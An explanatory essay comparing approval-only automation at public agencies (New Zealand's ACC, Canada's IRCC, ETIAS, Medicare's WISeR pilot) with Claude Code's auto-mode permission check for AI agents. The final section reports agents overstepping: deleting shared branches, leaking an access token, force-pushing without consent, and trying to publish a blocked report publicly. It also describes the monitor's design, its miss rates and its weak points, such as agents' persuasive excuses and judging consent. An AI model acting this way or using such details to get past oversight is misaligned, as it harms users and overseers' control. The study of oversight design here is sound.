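# Automating approvals and leaving refusals to people: lessons from public administration for human approval of AI agent actions

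## Two ways of dividing decisions between machines and people

Under approval-only automation, a computer may approve a case or refer it to a person, but may not refuse it. Some public bodies handle routine applications this way. New Zealand's public accident insurer, the Accident Compensation Corporation (ACC), uses software to accept simple injury claims. Canada's immigration department, Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), uses software to approve all or part of simple applications. At both agencies, an officer (a public employee) decides the cases the software does not approve, and only an officer can refuse one.

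Developers of AI agents have arrived at a similar arrangement. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions itself, such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. Allowing every action is risky, and asking a person to approve each one wears the person out, so developers let low-risk actions run without approval and block riskier ones or hold them for a person to decide. The public offices have worked this way for longer. An internal review from 2019, which ACC (2022) released on request, dates the start of the insurer's software to September 2018, years before such agents came into use. Developers may therefore be able to learn from the public offices' experience.

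### What an officer does with an application

When a person applies for a permit, a benefit, a visa or compensation for an injury, an officer establishes the facts, checks them against the conditions in the law, and makes an administrative decision. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* defines this, in short, as any decision that could affect legal rights, privileges or interests. A favourable decision gives the applicant what they asked for, while an adverse one refuses it, reduces it or takes it away.

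The amount of work between application and decision depends on the case. For an ordinary injury claim, New Zealand's *Accident Compensation Act 2001* requires the insurer to investigate at its own expense, as far as reasonably necessary. Within 21 days, the insurer must either decide or tell the claimant that it needs more information. It can ask for medical records or send the claimant for a medical assessment. In Canada, according to IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications*, an officer handling a request for a visitor record (the document that lets a visitor stay longer) checks eligibility unless software has already approved that part. The officer then runs security and criminal background checks and makes the final decision.

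A refusal usually takes more effort than an approval, in large part because of the law. The clearest example is the administrative procedure act of the German state of Bavaria (*BayVwVfG*, published by Gesetze Bayern), which requires an authority to give reasons with a written decision unless the decision grants an application and does not encroach on anyone else's rights. Canada's federal rules are similar. Under the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a department using a system at the higher impact levels must send a meaningful explanation with any decision that denies a benefit or service and, where appropriate, tell the person how to challenge it. At the lower levels, a published, general explanation of common results is enough.

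The logic is presumably that only people who don't get what they asked for have something to appeal against. They need the reasons to judge whether the officer made a mistake, and they need to know where to complain.

ACC's *Decline Claim* (2024), a procedure for the insurer's own staff, shows how much work a refusal involves. The staff member checks that they have considered all the available information, then phones the client to explain. If the client mentions a new and relevant fact, the staff member puts the decision on hold and restarts the assessment. Otherwise they send the client a letter, copy it to the doctor or other provider who lodged the claim, and record the rationale. Staff do not phone about wilfully self-inflicted injuries, because the call might cause the person further distress. A client whose claim the software accepts also gets a letter, but can be notified by automatic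 text message before it arrives.

The contrast has exceptions. In New Zealand every decision notice, even for an acceptance, must give reasons and explain the right to a review. The same Act does favour claimants in another way, by giving them cover automatically if the insurer misses the deadline. Approvals can be made with little procedure as long as they affect only the applicant, but they can also burden other people. For example, a New Zealand employer may ask for a review of a decision that a worker's injury happened on the job. The Bavarian exemption excludes this kind of case.

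### Approve or refer

Stripped of local detail, the approval-only rule is a procedure with two outputs.

1. An application arrives, and the software compares it with rules that describe routine cases, the ones an officer would very probably approve.
2. If the application fits, the software approves it, or approves the part of it that the software covers.
3. If the application does not fit, for whatever reason, the software passes it to an officer. It is now a referred case.
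4. The officer decides the referred case, and may approve or refuse it.

Shortly before the launch, ACC wrote in *Claims approval process* that "the process can only approve claims, it cannot decline them." IRCC's *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions*, a briefing note for Parliament's question period, contains the same rule for Canada. IRCC says elsewhere that its tools do not recommend refusals either.

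ACC's *How we assess claims* illustrates the two outputs with two imaginary clients. John trips while walking his dog and sprains an ankle. The software accepts his claim at once, and he can take his claim number to a physiotherapist. Jane falls off a cliff while hiking and gets a hernia from a blow to the abdomen. External force does not often cause hernias, and ACC generally does not cover them, so the software passes her claim to a member of staff instead of declining it. The staff instructions that ACC (2024) released describe a claim like hers as one that the software "has not been able to accept".

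Under this arrangement, if the software wrongly fails to approve a claim, the mistake delays the claim rather than ending it. ACC promised that assessors would consider referred claims the same way they had previously considered all claims. It is harder to know whether an officer does look at a file the same way after software has not approved it.

### What an AI agent asks permission for

Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, is a convenient example because the company has published a good deal about how it works. An action is one use of one tool, such as reading a file, changing a file, running a command, or fetching a web page. Programmers can join several commands into a single line. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that Anthropic's automatic check treats the whole chain as one action, so one approval can cover several steps.

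A permission prompt shows a person one proposed action, which runs only if they approve it. Under the older default, described in Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, every file change and command produced a prompt. Since August 2026, new sessions on most subscription plans have started with an automatic check instead, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An automatic check is the set of rules, or the model, that assigns each action to a risk tier. A risk tier is a class of actions that get the same treatment, such as running freely, being checked automatically, or being referred to a person.

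Suppose a clinic's booking website shows appointments an hour late after the clocks change, and the clinic's developer tells an agent to fix it. The agent reads the project's files and searches them for the code that handles time. These steps run freely because they alter nothing. The agent then changes four lines in one file, which also runs freely because the project is under version control, a system that records every change and lets the developer undo it. Next, the agent runs the project's tests. A test run is a command, and commands can do almost anything, so an automatic check screens it first and allows it. The agent then saves its work to a branch, a separate copy of the code that the public never sees, and nobody has to approve this step either.

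Next, the agent tries to publish the repair by pushing it to the main branch, from which the clinic's server builds the live site. The scheme pauses the agent here and prompts the developer for approval. If the developer approves, patients see the new version within minutes. The prompt shows a command of perhaps half a dozen words. To judge the repair, the developer has to open the changed file and look at the test results, but the prompt doesn't require them to do so.

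These steps follow the order of Claude Code's defaults fairly closely, with one simplification. By default, Anthropic's check blocks a push to the main branch, and the agent then looks for a safer route or asks the user. An agent's check can therefore refuse an action, which the public offices deliberately did not let their automated systems do.

### Four results, and a trap in the vocabulary

Any automatic check, in either setting, can be right or wrong in two ways.

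| | The case deserves approval, or the action is harmless | The case deserves refusal, or the action is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| **The check approves** | Right approval: the software accepts a sprained ankle; the agent corrects a typo | False approval: the software accepts an injury that no accident caused; the agent deletes a colleague's work |
| **The check refers or blocks** | False referral or false block: a valid claim waits for an officer; a harmless command stops | Right referral: an officer gets the invalid claim; a person sees the deletion before it happens |

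The word "false" is slightly misleading in the lower left cell. If the officer finds that ACC does cover Jane's hernia, her case counts as a false referral, even though it was sensible to send it to a person. Approval-only systems produce many such referrals by design. For example, IRCC expects officers to approve most of the visitor record applications that its tool does not approve.

How often each result occurs depends on the quality of the check and on the base rate, which is the share of all cases that should be refused, or of all actions that are dangerous. Suppose 10,000 cases come in and 1% of them should be refused. The check refers 90% of the bad cases to officers and, by mistake, 5% of the good ones. Officers then receive 90 bad cases and 495 good ones, so about 85% of the cases they see are fine. If the base rate rises to 10%, the same check sends them 900 bad cases and 450 good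 ones. Two thirds of the cases they see should then be refused, so their job changes from mostly approving cases to mostly refusing them.

The base rate of cases that deserve refusal can be low in practice. According to ACC, before its software went live, staff approved around 96% of claims without further information or investigation. If those approvals were sound, fewer than 4% of claims deserved refusal, since assessors also accepted some of the rest. The rate is harder to estimate for agents. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts and thinks that most of the prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. It also suspects that many users click without reading, which would make the approval rate poor evidence of how many actions were harmless.

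The sources on these systems also use "false positive" in opposite senses. In ACC's 2019 review, a false positive is a claim that the software found acceptable and that assessors later declined. Staff had found 7 among about 37,000 checked claims, or 0.02%. Anthropic's false positives are harmless actions that its check blocked, and it gives a rate of 0.4%. The two rates measure opposite mistakes, so comparing them does not show which system errs less often. Mistakes of the kind ACC counted are false negatives in Anthropic's terms, and Anthropic gives a rate of 17% for them, measured on 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped.

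Even the 0.02% and 17% figures are not directly comparable, because they have different denominators. ACC's figure is the share of its software's approvals that were wrong, while Anthropic's is the share of dangerous actions that were approved. If 1% of cases should not be approved, a check that approved everything would score 1% on ACC's measure and 100% on Anthropic's. The terms "false approval" and "false referral" at least make clear which mistake someone is counting.

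### Where the sorting can go wrong

Besides plain errors by the check, there are three weaknesses on the human side.

Pre-filtering bias is a distortion of human decisions, or of their timing, caused by automatically sorting the cases beforehand. For example, a teacher who receives essays already sorted into "fine" and "doubtful" piles will probably read the doubtful ones looking for faults, and may also return them later.

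Approval fatigue is the decline in a person's attention as they face repeated requests to approve mostly harmless things. Cookie notices have this effect on nearly everybody. After seeing many of them, people click "accept" without reading.

An accountability gap exists when a decision has done harm but nobody can properly explain it or answer for it. For example, a bank freezes a customer's card, the branch blames head office's software, head office replies that the branch could have overridden the freeze, and the customer never learns why it happened.

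All three worries have already come up around real systems, with varying amounts of evidence. Meurrens on Immigration's *Artificial Intelligence and Canadian Immigration* suggests, as a presumption and not a finding, that a visa officer who knows an application's tier might be swayed by it. Anthropic gives approval fatigue as a reason for building its automatic check. New Canadian Media reports in *Canada says a human always decides your visa* that applicants whom Canada has refused or kept waiting often have no way of knowing whether automated sorting was used in their case.

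The public offices let their software approve applications but leave refusals to people, because a wrong refusal hurts the applicant, while a wrong approval usually hurts nobody in particular. With an AI agent, an approval lets it put code on a live website or delete files, while a mistaken block may only require a second attempt. Do the reasons for letting a machine only approve still hold when an approval means that an agent acts?

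## How approval-only systems work in public offices

Under the approval-only rule, an office still has to choose how much certainty to require before the software approves a case, and how much of the decision that approval covers. ACC's software can accept a whole injury claim, while IRCC's usually approves only one part of an application and an officer handles the rest.

### New Zealand: a score for every injury

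Before September 2018, people at ACC handled every claim. According to ACC's *Privacy Impact Assessment* (2018), about 8,000 claims arrived each day for some 69 staff in Dunedin and Hamilton. A staff member matched the claim to the client's record, corrected the address, coded the accident for ACC's statistics and decided on cover (ACC's word for accepting that an injury falls under the scheme), while trying to meet targets for speed and accuracy. If nothing was missing from the form, a claim for an injury outside work took about 30 seconds, so for most claims the software replaced a quick check by a busy person.

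ACC wanted software that could predict which claims its staff would accept, and its technical report on the models compared three ways of building it (ACC, 2018). Simple written rules, such as accepting a certain diagnosis unless the description mentions a gradual process, are easy to understand but become unwieldy once more than two facts matter. Neural networks and similar methods tend to be slightly more accurate, but their results are hard to explain. ACC chose logistic regression, an older statistical method that can handle many facts and still lets people trace the result.

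A logistic regression works much like a points table. Each fact about a claim has a value, positive or negative. The software adds the values up to a total, *s*, and converts the total into a probability, *p*, that ACC would accept the claim:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}}$$

A total of 4 gives a probability of about 98%, and a total of 7 gives about 99.9%. ACC calls the result the probability-of-acceptance score. Anyone can find out why a claim scored badly by looking up which values lowered the total.

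The values came from 12 million anonymised claims lodged between 2010 and 2016. Because ACC had accepted nearly all of them, a model that accepted everything would have been right 96% of the time. The developers therefore gave the declined claims extra weight, raising their share of the training data from 4% to 15%.

A model trained this way learns what ACC's staff did, which is not always what the law required. If assessors routinely approved some kind of invalid claim, the model would learn to approve it too. ACC dealt with part of this problem by training on the latest decision about each claim rather than the first, so that the model also learned from later corrections, but a mistake that nobody noticed would still be treated as a correct decision.

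### What goes into the score

The diagnosis counts for more than all the other facts combined. ACC's system has more than 80,000 possible diagnoses, each with its own value, and for common diagnoses the value reflects how often ACC had accepted those claims. The other facts are the delay between the accident and the claim, where the accident happened, how recently ACC declined a claim from the same client, the record of the doctor or other provider who lodged the claim, certain key terms in the description, and the client's age, which matters least. ACC left out gender and ethnicity, and its tests found only minor differences in results between groups.

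The provider's record is the most debatable of these, because two people with the same sprain can get different scores if they went to different clinics. ACC's reason for using it was that acceptance rates varied widely among its roughly 30,000 providers, partly because some filled in the forms better than others. This would be hard to defend if the system could decline claims. It is much less unfair when the system can only refer them, since the patient of a careless clinic then gets a human assessment instead of an instant answer.

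The key terms affect the score in a similar way. "Yawn", for example, lowers it because ACC covers injuries from an external force, and a yawn is not one. The word alone does not decide the claim, but it makes it more likely that a person will read it.

ACC used a cruder method for rare injuries. If it had seen a diagnosis fewer than 30 times, or accepted it fewer than 20 times, the developers gave that diagnosis a value of −1234.5. No combination of favourable facts can offset this value, so a staff member always decides. ACC used the same number for impossible data, such as a negative age. The software therefore refers cases to staff when there is too little past data to judge them, as well as when the evidence is against them.

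### Accepting a doubtful claim because it is cheap

If a claim scores above the threshold, the software can accept it. If it scores far below, it goes to a member of staff. A claim that falls just short can still be accepted after a check by a second model, which ACC calls the complexity model but which mainly predicts cost. This model uses the diagnosis, age and time off work, whether the client has earnings that ACC might have to replace, and what ACC has previously paid the client and on the same provider's claims. Words such as "mild" and "minor" in the description also suggest a low cost.

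If the predicted cost is low, the software accepts the claim after all. Suppose a claim has a 3% chance of being invalid, and ACC would pay $80 for treatment. Accepting it costs ACC an average of $2.40 in money it did not owe. Phoning the clinic would cost more than that in staff time.

ACC's software therefore approves claims for two reasons. It accepts most of them because they are almost certainly valid, and a few because checking them isn't worth the effort. ACC can justify the second group only because it can estimate the cost of a wrong approval in advance, and because that cost is small.

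### One claim from start to finish

As an example of a mixed claim, ACC describes a client with both an ankle sprain and alcohol poisoning. Suppose the client is a 21-year-old student who fell on steps in Dunedin, and a doctor lodges the claim the next day.

1. The software scores each diagnosis separately. The two share most of their facts: a short delay, an accident in New Zealand, no recent declined claim and the same doctor. The student's age lowers both scores a little, because people around 20 have the lowest acceptance rate.
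2. The sprain passes easily. ACC almost always accepts sprained ankles that come from a fall.
3. The alcohol poisoning falls below the threshold, since ACC does not generally cover it. It presumably falls too far below for the complexity model to rescue it.
4. A set of fixed rules, which ACC calls the rules engine, combines the two results. If any diagnosis on a claim fails, the whole claim goes to a member of staff. The student's sprain now has to wait along with the poisoning.
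5. A staff member reads the claim and decides. ACC sometimes declines one injury on a claim and covers another, so the student may well end up with cover for the ankle alone.

Had the doctor listed only the sprain, the software would probably have accepted the claim at once and sent the student a text message.

ACC could have let the software accept the ankle injury and refer the rest of the claim to a person, which would have been faster for the student. But the doubtful diagnosis may change how a person understands the whole accident, and under the 2018 design the software looked at each claim only once. The rule also matters for claims with many parts, as a form can list up to ten diagnoses and a single doubtful one sends the whole claim to a person.

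Staff always handle certain claims, regardless of their score: accidental deaths, injuries caused by medical treatment, conditions that developed gradually at work, what ACC calls sensitive claims (mental injury from sexual abuse or assault), and any claim that arrives a year or more after the accident. For everything else, ACC hoped the software would eventually accept up to 80% of claims, and ACC could move the thresholds to reach that figure.

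### Canada: approving one part of an application

IRCC began in 2018 with online visitor visa applications from China and India, and in January 2022 it added a model for all other countries. An officer who handles such an application must decide whether the applicant is eligible, meaning that they meet the conditions for the visa, such as being likely to leave Canada at the end of the visit. The officer must also decide whether the applicant is admissible, meaning that nothing else, such as a criminal record or a security risk, should keep them out.

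Suppose a retired teacher in Manila wants to visit her daughter in Toronto, and Canada approved an earlier visit six years ago. Software compares her application with rules for simple cases. An approval within the past ten years is one factor that can make a case simple, according to IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022). If she fits the rules, the software approves her eligibility. An officer then checks her admissibility and makes the final decision, and can reassess her eligibility if something casts doubt on it. If she does not fit the rules, an officer assesses both eligibility and admissibility.

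The rules come partly from officers and partly from data. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examines IRCC's published assessment of the visitor visa system and a review of it by Canada's National Research Council. The reviewers identified the statistical method as a decision tree, which sorts cases through a chain of simple questions that a person can follow from start to finish. The first question might be whether Canada has approved the applicant before, the next how long ago, and so on until the case reaches a group of past applications that officers nearly always approved.

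Like ACC, IRCC had lopsided data, because refusals made up a fairly small share of past decisions. ACC had given the rare cases more weight, whereas IRCC's developers used fewer of the common ones. The reviewers suggested more complex methods, but IRCC declined because it wanted to be able to explain the results. Both agencies gave up a little accuracy for that reason.

IRCC retrains its visa models every three months, a schedule that the reviewers endorsed. Applications change with the seasons, wars and economic conditions, so a model trained on last year's files may fit this year's badly. But retraining also carries a risk, because the model partly learns from its own decisions if its approvals go back into the training data as examples of good applications. IRCC sends some of the applications that the software would have approved to an officer for a full review, which gives it at least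 some independent decisions to compare with the software's.

IRCC reported in 2022 that the system made the eligibility assessment of simple files 87% faster. The overall time saved is less clear, because this figure covers only one stage for one kind of file, and the admissibility check takes as long as before.

### The tools on IRCC's list

As of 2026, IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department* lists nine systems that approve all or part of an application.

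| Application | What the computer may approve | Who or what produced the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Visitor visa, from outside Canada | Eligibility | Officers and data analysis |
| Visitor record | Eligibility | Officers and data analysis |
| Spouse or partner, already in Canada | Eligibility of sponsor and applicant | Officers and data analysis |
| Spouse or partner, overseas | Eligibility of sponsor and applicant | Officers and data analysis |
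| Privately sponsored refugee | The sponsor's part only | Officers |
| Work permit extension and post-graduation work permit | Eligibility | Officers |
| International Experience Canada work permit | Eligibility | Officers |
| Emergency travel from Ukraine | The whole application, in some cases | Officers |
| Electronic travel authorisation | The whole application, in some cases | Officers |

The last two automate more of the decision than the rest. Travellers who do not need a visa apply for an electronic travel authorisation before they fly to Canada, and the Ukrainian programme was an emergency measure. In both, the computer can decide eligibility and admissibility and issue the final approval without an officer looking at the application before the person travels.

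IRCC gives the computer this much authority only where officers wrote all of the rules. Where data analysis helped to produce them, an officer still makes the final decision. IRCC may not have chosen this pattern on principle, since a travel authorisation is simpler to decide than a spouse's permanent residence, and Ukrainians needed an answer quickly. The pattern is still sensible, because if an officer-written rule lets the wrong people in, someone can identify the faulty line, whereas an error in a rule derived from past data may be harder to notice.

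The same list includes nine tools that only distribute applications among officers, and another that gathers an applicant's details in a spreadsheet. Unlike the approval systems, one tool looks for patterns in applications in which officers have confirmed fraud or other misuse. IRCC then uses these patterns to pick out new applications that may need more checking. IRCC says that the officers who decide these applications do not see the tool's results directly. The tool cannot refuse anyone, but a department that automates only approvals can evidently still automate the selection of applications for extra checking.

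In a February 2026 briefing note for its minister, IRCC also writes that it does not use "intelligent automation", by which it means AI that learns and makes decisions. This understates what the system does, since it takes its rules partly from data, updates them every three months and approves eligibility by itself. IRCC may mean that experts vet the rules before use and that the rules stay fixed until the next update. Those limits make the system easier to control, but it still learns from data.

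### How Canada grades automated systems

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat requires federal departments to publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they start using an automated decision system. The requirement also covers systems that only help with a decision. According to the Government of Canada's guide, a department cannot avoid the rules by having an officer make the final decision. IRCC's electronic travel authorisation has no assessment because IRCC built the system before the rules existed.

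The assessment is a questionnaire, which for the visitor visa system had 65 questions about risks and 41 about measures to reduce them. The answers produce a score that places the system on one of four impact levels. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the level depends on factors such as how long the effects of a decision last and whether anyone can reverse them. Safeguards do not lower the level, so a department cannot bring a risky system down to level 2 by promising to monitor it closely.

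| Level | Effect of a decision | What the directive asks of people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Little or none; reversible and brief | No person has to take part in individual decisions |
| 2 | Moderate; usually reversible | The same, but at least one expert reviews the system |
| 3 | High; hard to reverse | A person makes the final decision, and at least one expert reviews the system |
| 4 | Very high; irreversible and perpetual | A person makes the final decision, and experts review the system |

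Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat (2025) requires an expert review for every system at level 2 or above. The reviewers check the system's design rather than individual cases.

IRCC's visitor visa system is at level 2. At that level, the directive's rule on human involvement allows fully automated decisions and does not limit them to approvals. The ban on automatic refusals is IRCC's own policy, and it is stricter than the directive requires at this level.

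The ban also helps keep the rating low. IRCC assessed the effect on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact", partly because the system automates only positive decisions. Das and colleagues contrast this with applicants' Reddit posts about job offers that may lapse and a pregnant woman who hopes her parents will get their visas before the birth. People who post about their visas are not a representative sample of applicants, and they usually can't tell whether software was used in their case. But the posts do show that waiting has serious consequences for some people, which assessors can easily overlook if they count only refusals as harm.

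### Europe: approval unless a database objects

The European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS) applies the same rule to travellers who can enter most of Europe without a visa. They will have to apply online before they travel, and a computer will compare their details with EU databases. The databases include records of visas, border crossings and criminal convictions, as well as alerts about wanted people, according to the *ETIAS Info Pack* (2026).

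Under the EU's 2018 regulation, the computer issues the authorisation automatically if it finds no match. If it finds one, staff at a central office check whether the match concerns the applicant, since many people share a name and a birthday. If it does, staff in the responsible country decide whether to issue or refuse the authorisation.

ETIAS is not operating yet, so any claim about how well it sorts travellers is a guess. The information pack of February 2026 still gave the last quarter of the year as the start date. In August, Euronews' *Europe delays ETIAS travel permit again* (2026) reported an indefinite delay. In *ETIAS launch delayed again as border control warns of scam sites*, Corry (2026) reported that the application site was still closed in October and that there was no new launch date. He traces the delay to the Entry/Exit System, the EU's new register of border crossings.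 More than 150 fraudulent websites have already appeared.

### The United States: when a refusal earns money

Medicare is the US government's health insurance, mainly for people aged 65 and over. Under traditional Medicare, doctors have rarely had to ask permission before treating a patient. On January 1, 2026, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, began the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) pilot in six states. The pilot requires advance approval for more than a dozen procedures, including steroid injections for back pain and implanted nerve stimulators. Private companies review the requests with the help of AI. CMS excluded emergencies and any service where a delay would put the patient at substantial risk.

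The companies work under an approval-only rule. CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025) lets them use technology to "affirm" a request, meaning they find that Medicare will probably pay for the treatment. A human clinician with relevant expertise must review every decision not to affirm. If a request is not affirmed, the patient's doctor can resubmit it as often as they like and ask to discuss it with a clinician. The doctor can also provide the treatment, bill Medicare and appeal if it doesn't pay. Doctors may skip the request, but they then face a review before Medicare pays.

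Unusually, the companies earn a percentage of what Medicare saves on requests that did not lead to a paid claim. They earn nothing from an automatic approval but get a fee for a refusal that stands, and they supply the clinicians who review refusals. To counter this incentive, CMS takes the fee back if an appeal succeeds, pays only once for repeated refusals of the same request within 120 days, and cuts the pay of companies that score badly on quality. These measures discourage refusals that a doctor is likely to fight, but do less to prevent wrong refusals that the doctor and patient accept.

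The launch was rough. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) describes letters in which CMS confronted four of the six companies within the first three months. The New Jersey company had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days, although the limit for an initial decision was three days. The Arizona company had sent no decision letters. CMS also asked the Washington company about "denial patterns" that raised doubts about whether it was following the rules. The companies that replied mostly blamed the rushed launch.

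The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained the letters by suing CMS. It had already released about 1,000 pages of other records in September. Cohen (2026), in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, reads those records as evidence of widespread delays and denials, along with reports of harm to patients. Doctors and patients who spoke to Tahir (2026), in *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, also complained of red tape. As Hanson points out, the letters do not establish that anyone lost care they needed. More specific evidence comes from the Washington state hospital association, which surveyed 16 hospitals and found that procedures they used to complete in about two weeks now took four to eight weeks just to get approval. Hospitals have an interest in the outcome, but a change of that size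 is hard to dismiss.

Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett, two health policy researchers, have made the one proper comparison so far, between the six states and others over the first six months. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) summarizes their results. Steroid injections fell by about 15% relative to the other states and the remaining targeted services by about 20%, while untargeted services did not change significantly. The data covered patients in general, not only those on Medicare, so the effect on Medicare patients may have been larger.

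University of Minnesota's *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use* notes that the study cannot tell whether the drop was in necessary or unnecessary care. The drop also doesn't show how many requests clinicians refused. Some doctors may have stopped offering a procedure to avoid the paperwork, and a rule about who may refuse requests does not protect their patients, because no request is made.

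### What the designs share and where they differ

In all of these systems, someone can review an automatic approval later. ACC can withdraw cover if new medical facts emerge, and a Canadian officer can reopen a visitor's eligibility. A border guard can turn away a traveller who has an authorisation. Medicare calls its affirmations provisional and pays only if the later claim is in order. The timing of the review varies. In the Canadian visa system it comes before the applicant gets anything, while at ACC the client may have finished their physiotherapy by then.

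The systems also handle unfamiliar cases differently. ACC's software approves a claim only if there is enough evidence in its favour, so claims for injuries it has rarely processed go to a person. ETIAS will approve a traveller unless it finds evidence against them, so someone who appears in no database will get through. This may be acceptable for ETIAS because nearly all tourists are harmless and a border guard still sees each of them, but its approvals can be no more reliable than its databases.

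For applicants, the largest difference is whether the check existed before the software. ACC and IRCC officers already checked every case, and the software let simple cases skip part of the queue. WISeR introduced the software along with a new check. A patient in Arizona whose request goes to a clinician has the same formal protection as a New Zealander with a doubtful hernia claim, but a year earlier the patient's doctor would not have had to ask for approval.

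## How AI agents' actions are sorted for approval

ACC's software checks each claim once, but a programming agent may take hundreds of actions in an afternoon. Each action needs a decision before it runs, so most of the sorting has to be fast and use little compute. The best-documented design is auto mode, the automatic check in Claude Code, whose rules and error rates Anthropic published in March 2026.

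Incidents inside Anthropic shaped the design of auto mode. Agents had deleted shared branches after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and tried to alter a live database. Each agent was trying to help but went further than the user intended, which Anthropic calls overeager behaviour. Auto mode mainly targets this behaviour and honest mistakes, such as an agent assuming that a shared resource is a test copy.

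### Three tiers

Claude Code compares each action with three tiers in order.

1. Tier 1 covers tools that cannot change anything, such as reading a file or searching the code. These run freely. So does anything the user's own rules allow, although auto mode suspends rules broad enough to let the agent run any code at all.
2. Tier 2 covers changes to files inside the project folder. These also run freely, because the user can inspect and undo them through version control.
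3. Tier 3 covers everything else, including commands, web requests, changes outside the project folder and the launch of further agents. A separate model checks each of these actions before it runs.

Tiers 1 and 2 are fixed rules, like the ones IRCC's officers write. They sort actions by type, with little regard for what a particular action would do. But code that an agent writes into a project file can do damage once a command runs it. So if the agent saves a script and then runs it, the tier 3 model has to assess what the script would do, even if the command looks harmless.

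### A quick look and a careful one

The tier 3 check has two stages. In the first, the model reads a record of the session and answers yes or no, without reasoning, on whether to block the action. Its instructions are to lean towards blocking. If the answer is no, the action runs. If the answer is yes, the model reads the same record again, this time with instructions to reason carefully, and the second answer is final. Careful reasoning takes time and money, so Anthropic uses it only on actions flagged in the first stage.

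ACC's complexity model likewise assesses only claims that failed an earlier test. In both systems, the later check can only release what the earlier one stopped, so it can reduce false referrals or false blocks but cannot catch anything the earlier check let through.

### What the model reads

Anthropic gives the model the user's messages and a list of the agent's actions. It removes the agent's comments, because an agent can make persuasive excuses, such as claiming that the user implicitly approved a step earlier. It also removes tool outputs, such as the contents of files and web pages, because an attacker could have planted instructions in them.

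When Anthropic tested a version that left in the agent's comments and the tool results, the model became worse at recognising overreach. When it took out the user's messages along with these, the model missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. In the version Anthropic chose, if the agent tries to delete a job called "abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the model can't determine whether the agent looked it up or made it up.

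### How the model decides whether the user agreed

By default, more than twenty rules block actions that destroy or leak data, weaken security, rely on code or services the agent has no reason to trust, bypass review, or interfere with other people's work. The model checks these rules first, then a short list of exceptions, and finally what the user has asked for.

Judging what the user wants is the hardest part. Under the rules, a request authorises what it names, and anything the agent chose by itself counts as unauthorised. One user told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched the cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Auto mode is meant to block this, because the job might belong to someone else. The model should also treat "can we fix this?" as a question, not an instruction.

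Agents can also delegate work to other agents, known as subagents. A subagent receives its instructions as a user message, so anything in them would appear to come from the user. The model therefore checks the task at the moment of delegation, while the user's actual request is still available to it. It then checks the subagent's work before the first agent receives the result.

### What happens after a block

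When the model blocks an action, the agent receives the refusal and an instruction to look for a safer way and not to work around the block. For example, an agent at Anthropic failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the attempt and prompted the user to decide what to do next.

Claude Code also calls in a person after three blocks in a row or twenty in one session. False blocks come in clusters. For example, if the model lacks the information that the company owns a certain server, it may block every attempt to use it. Repeated blocks usually mean that this kind of information is missing, according to *Permission modes* in Anthropic's current documentation for Claude Code. If false blocks were independent of each other, harmless work would almost never reach either limit. At a false block rate of 0.4%, the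 chance that the model would block three given harmless actions in a row would be 0.004³, or about one in 16 million.

### The March 2026 test

Anthropic tested the check on three sets of actions. The first contained harmless actions from its employees' ordinary work with Claude Code. The second contained overreaching actions from real sessions, which an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards. For the third, Anthropic generated synthetic attempts to send private data out of the company.

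| Test set | Error counted | After the quick look | After both looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overreaching actions | Dangerous actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic data leaks | Dangerous actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The careful look removed nearly all the false blocks but let more dangerous actions through. Let *m*₁ be the share of dangerous actions that the quick look misses, and *r* the share of the remaining ones that the careful look releases. The whole check then misses

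$$m = m_1 + (1 - m_1)\,r$$

For the overreaching actions, *m*₁ is 6.6% and *m* is 17%, so the careful look releases about 11% (*r*) of those that the quick look had stopped. It releases about 95% of the harmless actions that the quick look had stopped, so it is good at telling the two apart.

The 17% figure is rough because it comes from about 9 of 52 actions. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The set also includes only overreach that somebody noticed. If unnoticed overreach is also harder for a model to recognise, the true rate would be higher.

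The share of blocked actions that are really dangerous depends on how common dangerous actions are, as well as on the check's two error rates. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous. Out of 10,000 actions, the check would block about 8 dangerous ones and 40 harmless ones, and let about 2 dangerous ones through. Five out of six blocks would be false, even though the check blocks only 0.4% of harmless actions.

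### Why most misses concerned consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model recognised that the agent was about to do something dangerous, either deleting something or force-pushing, which overwrites the shared history of the code. But it wrongly concluded that the user had agreed. For example, one user had said "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or set of proposed changes to the code). An agent might do this by force-pushing, but the user never mentioned that. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the model treated this as permission for the new one.

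The difference makes sense because danger is usually visible in the command itself and doesn't depend on who asked for it, while consent depends on what a busy person meant by a few casual words. This may also be why the careful check lets more actions through than the quick one, since a model that reasons for longer has more chances to find something in the conversation that resembles permission.

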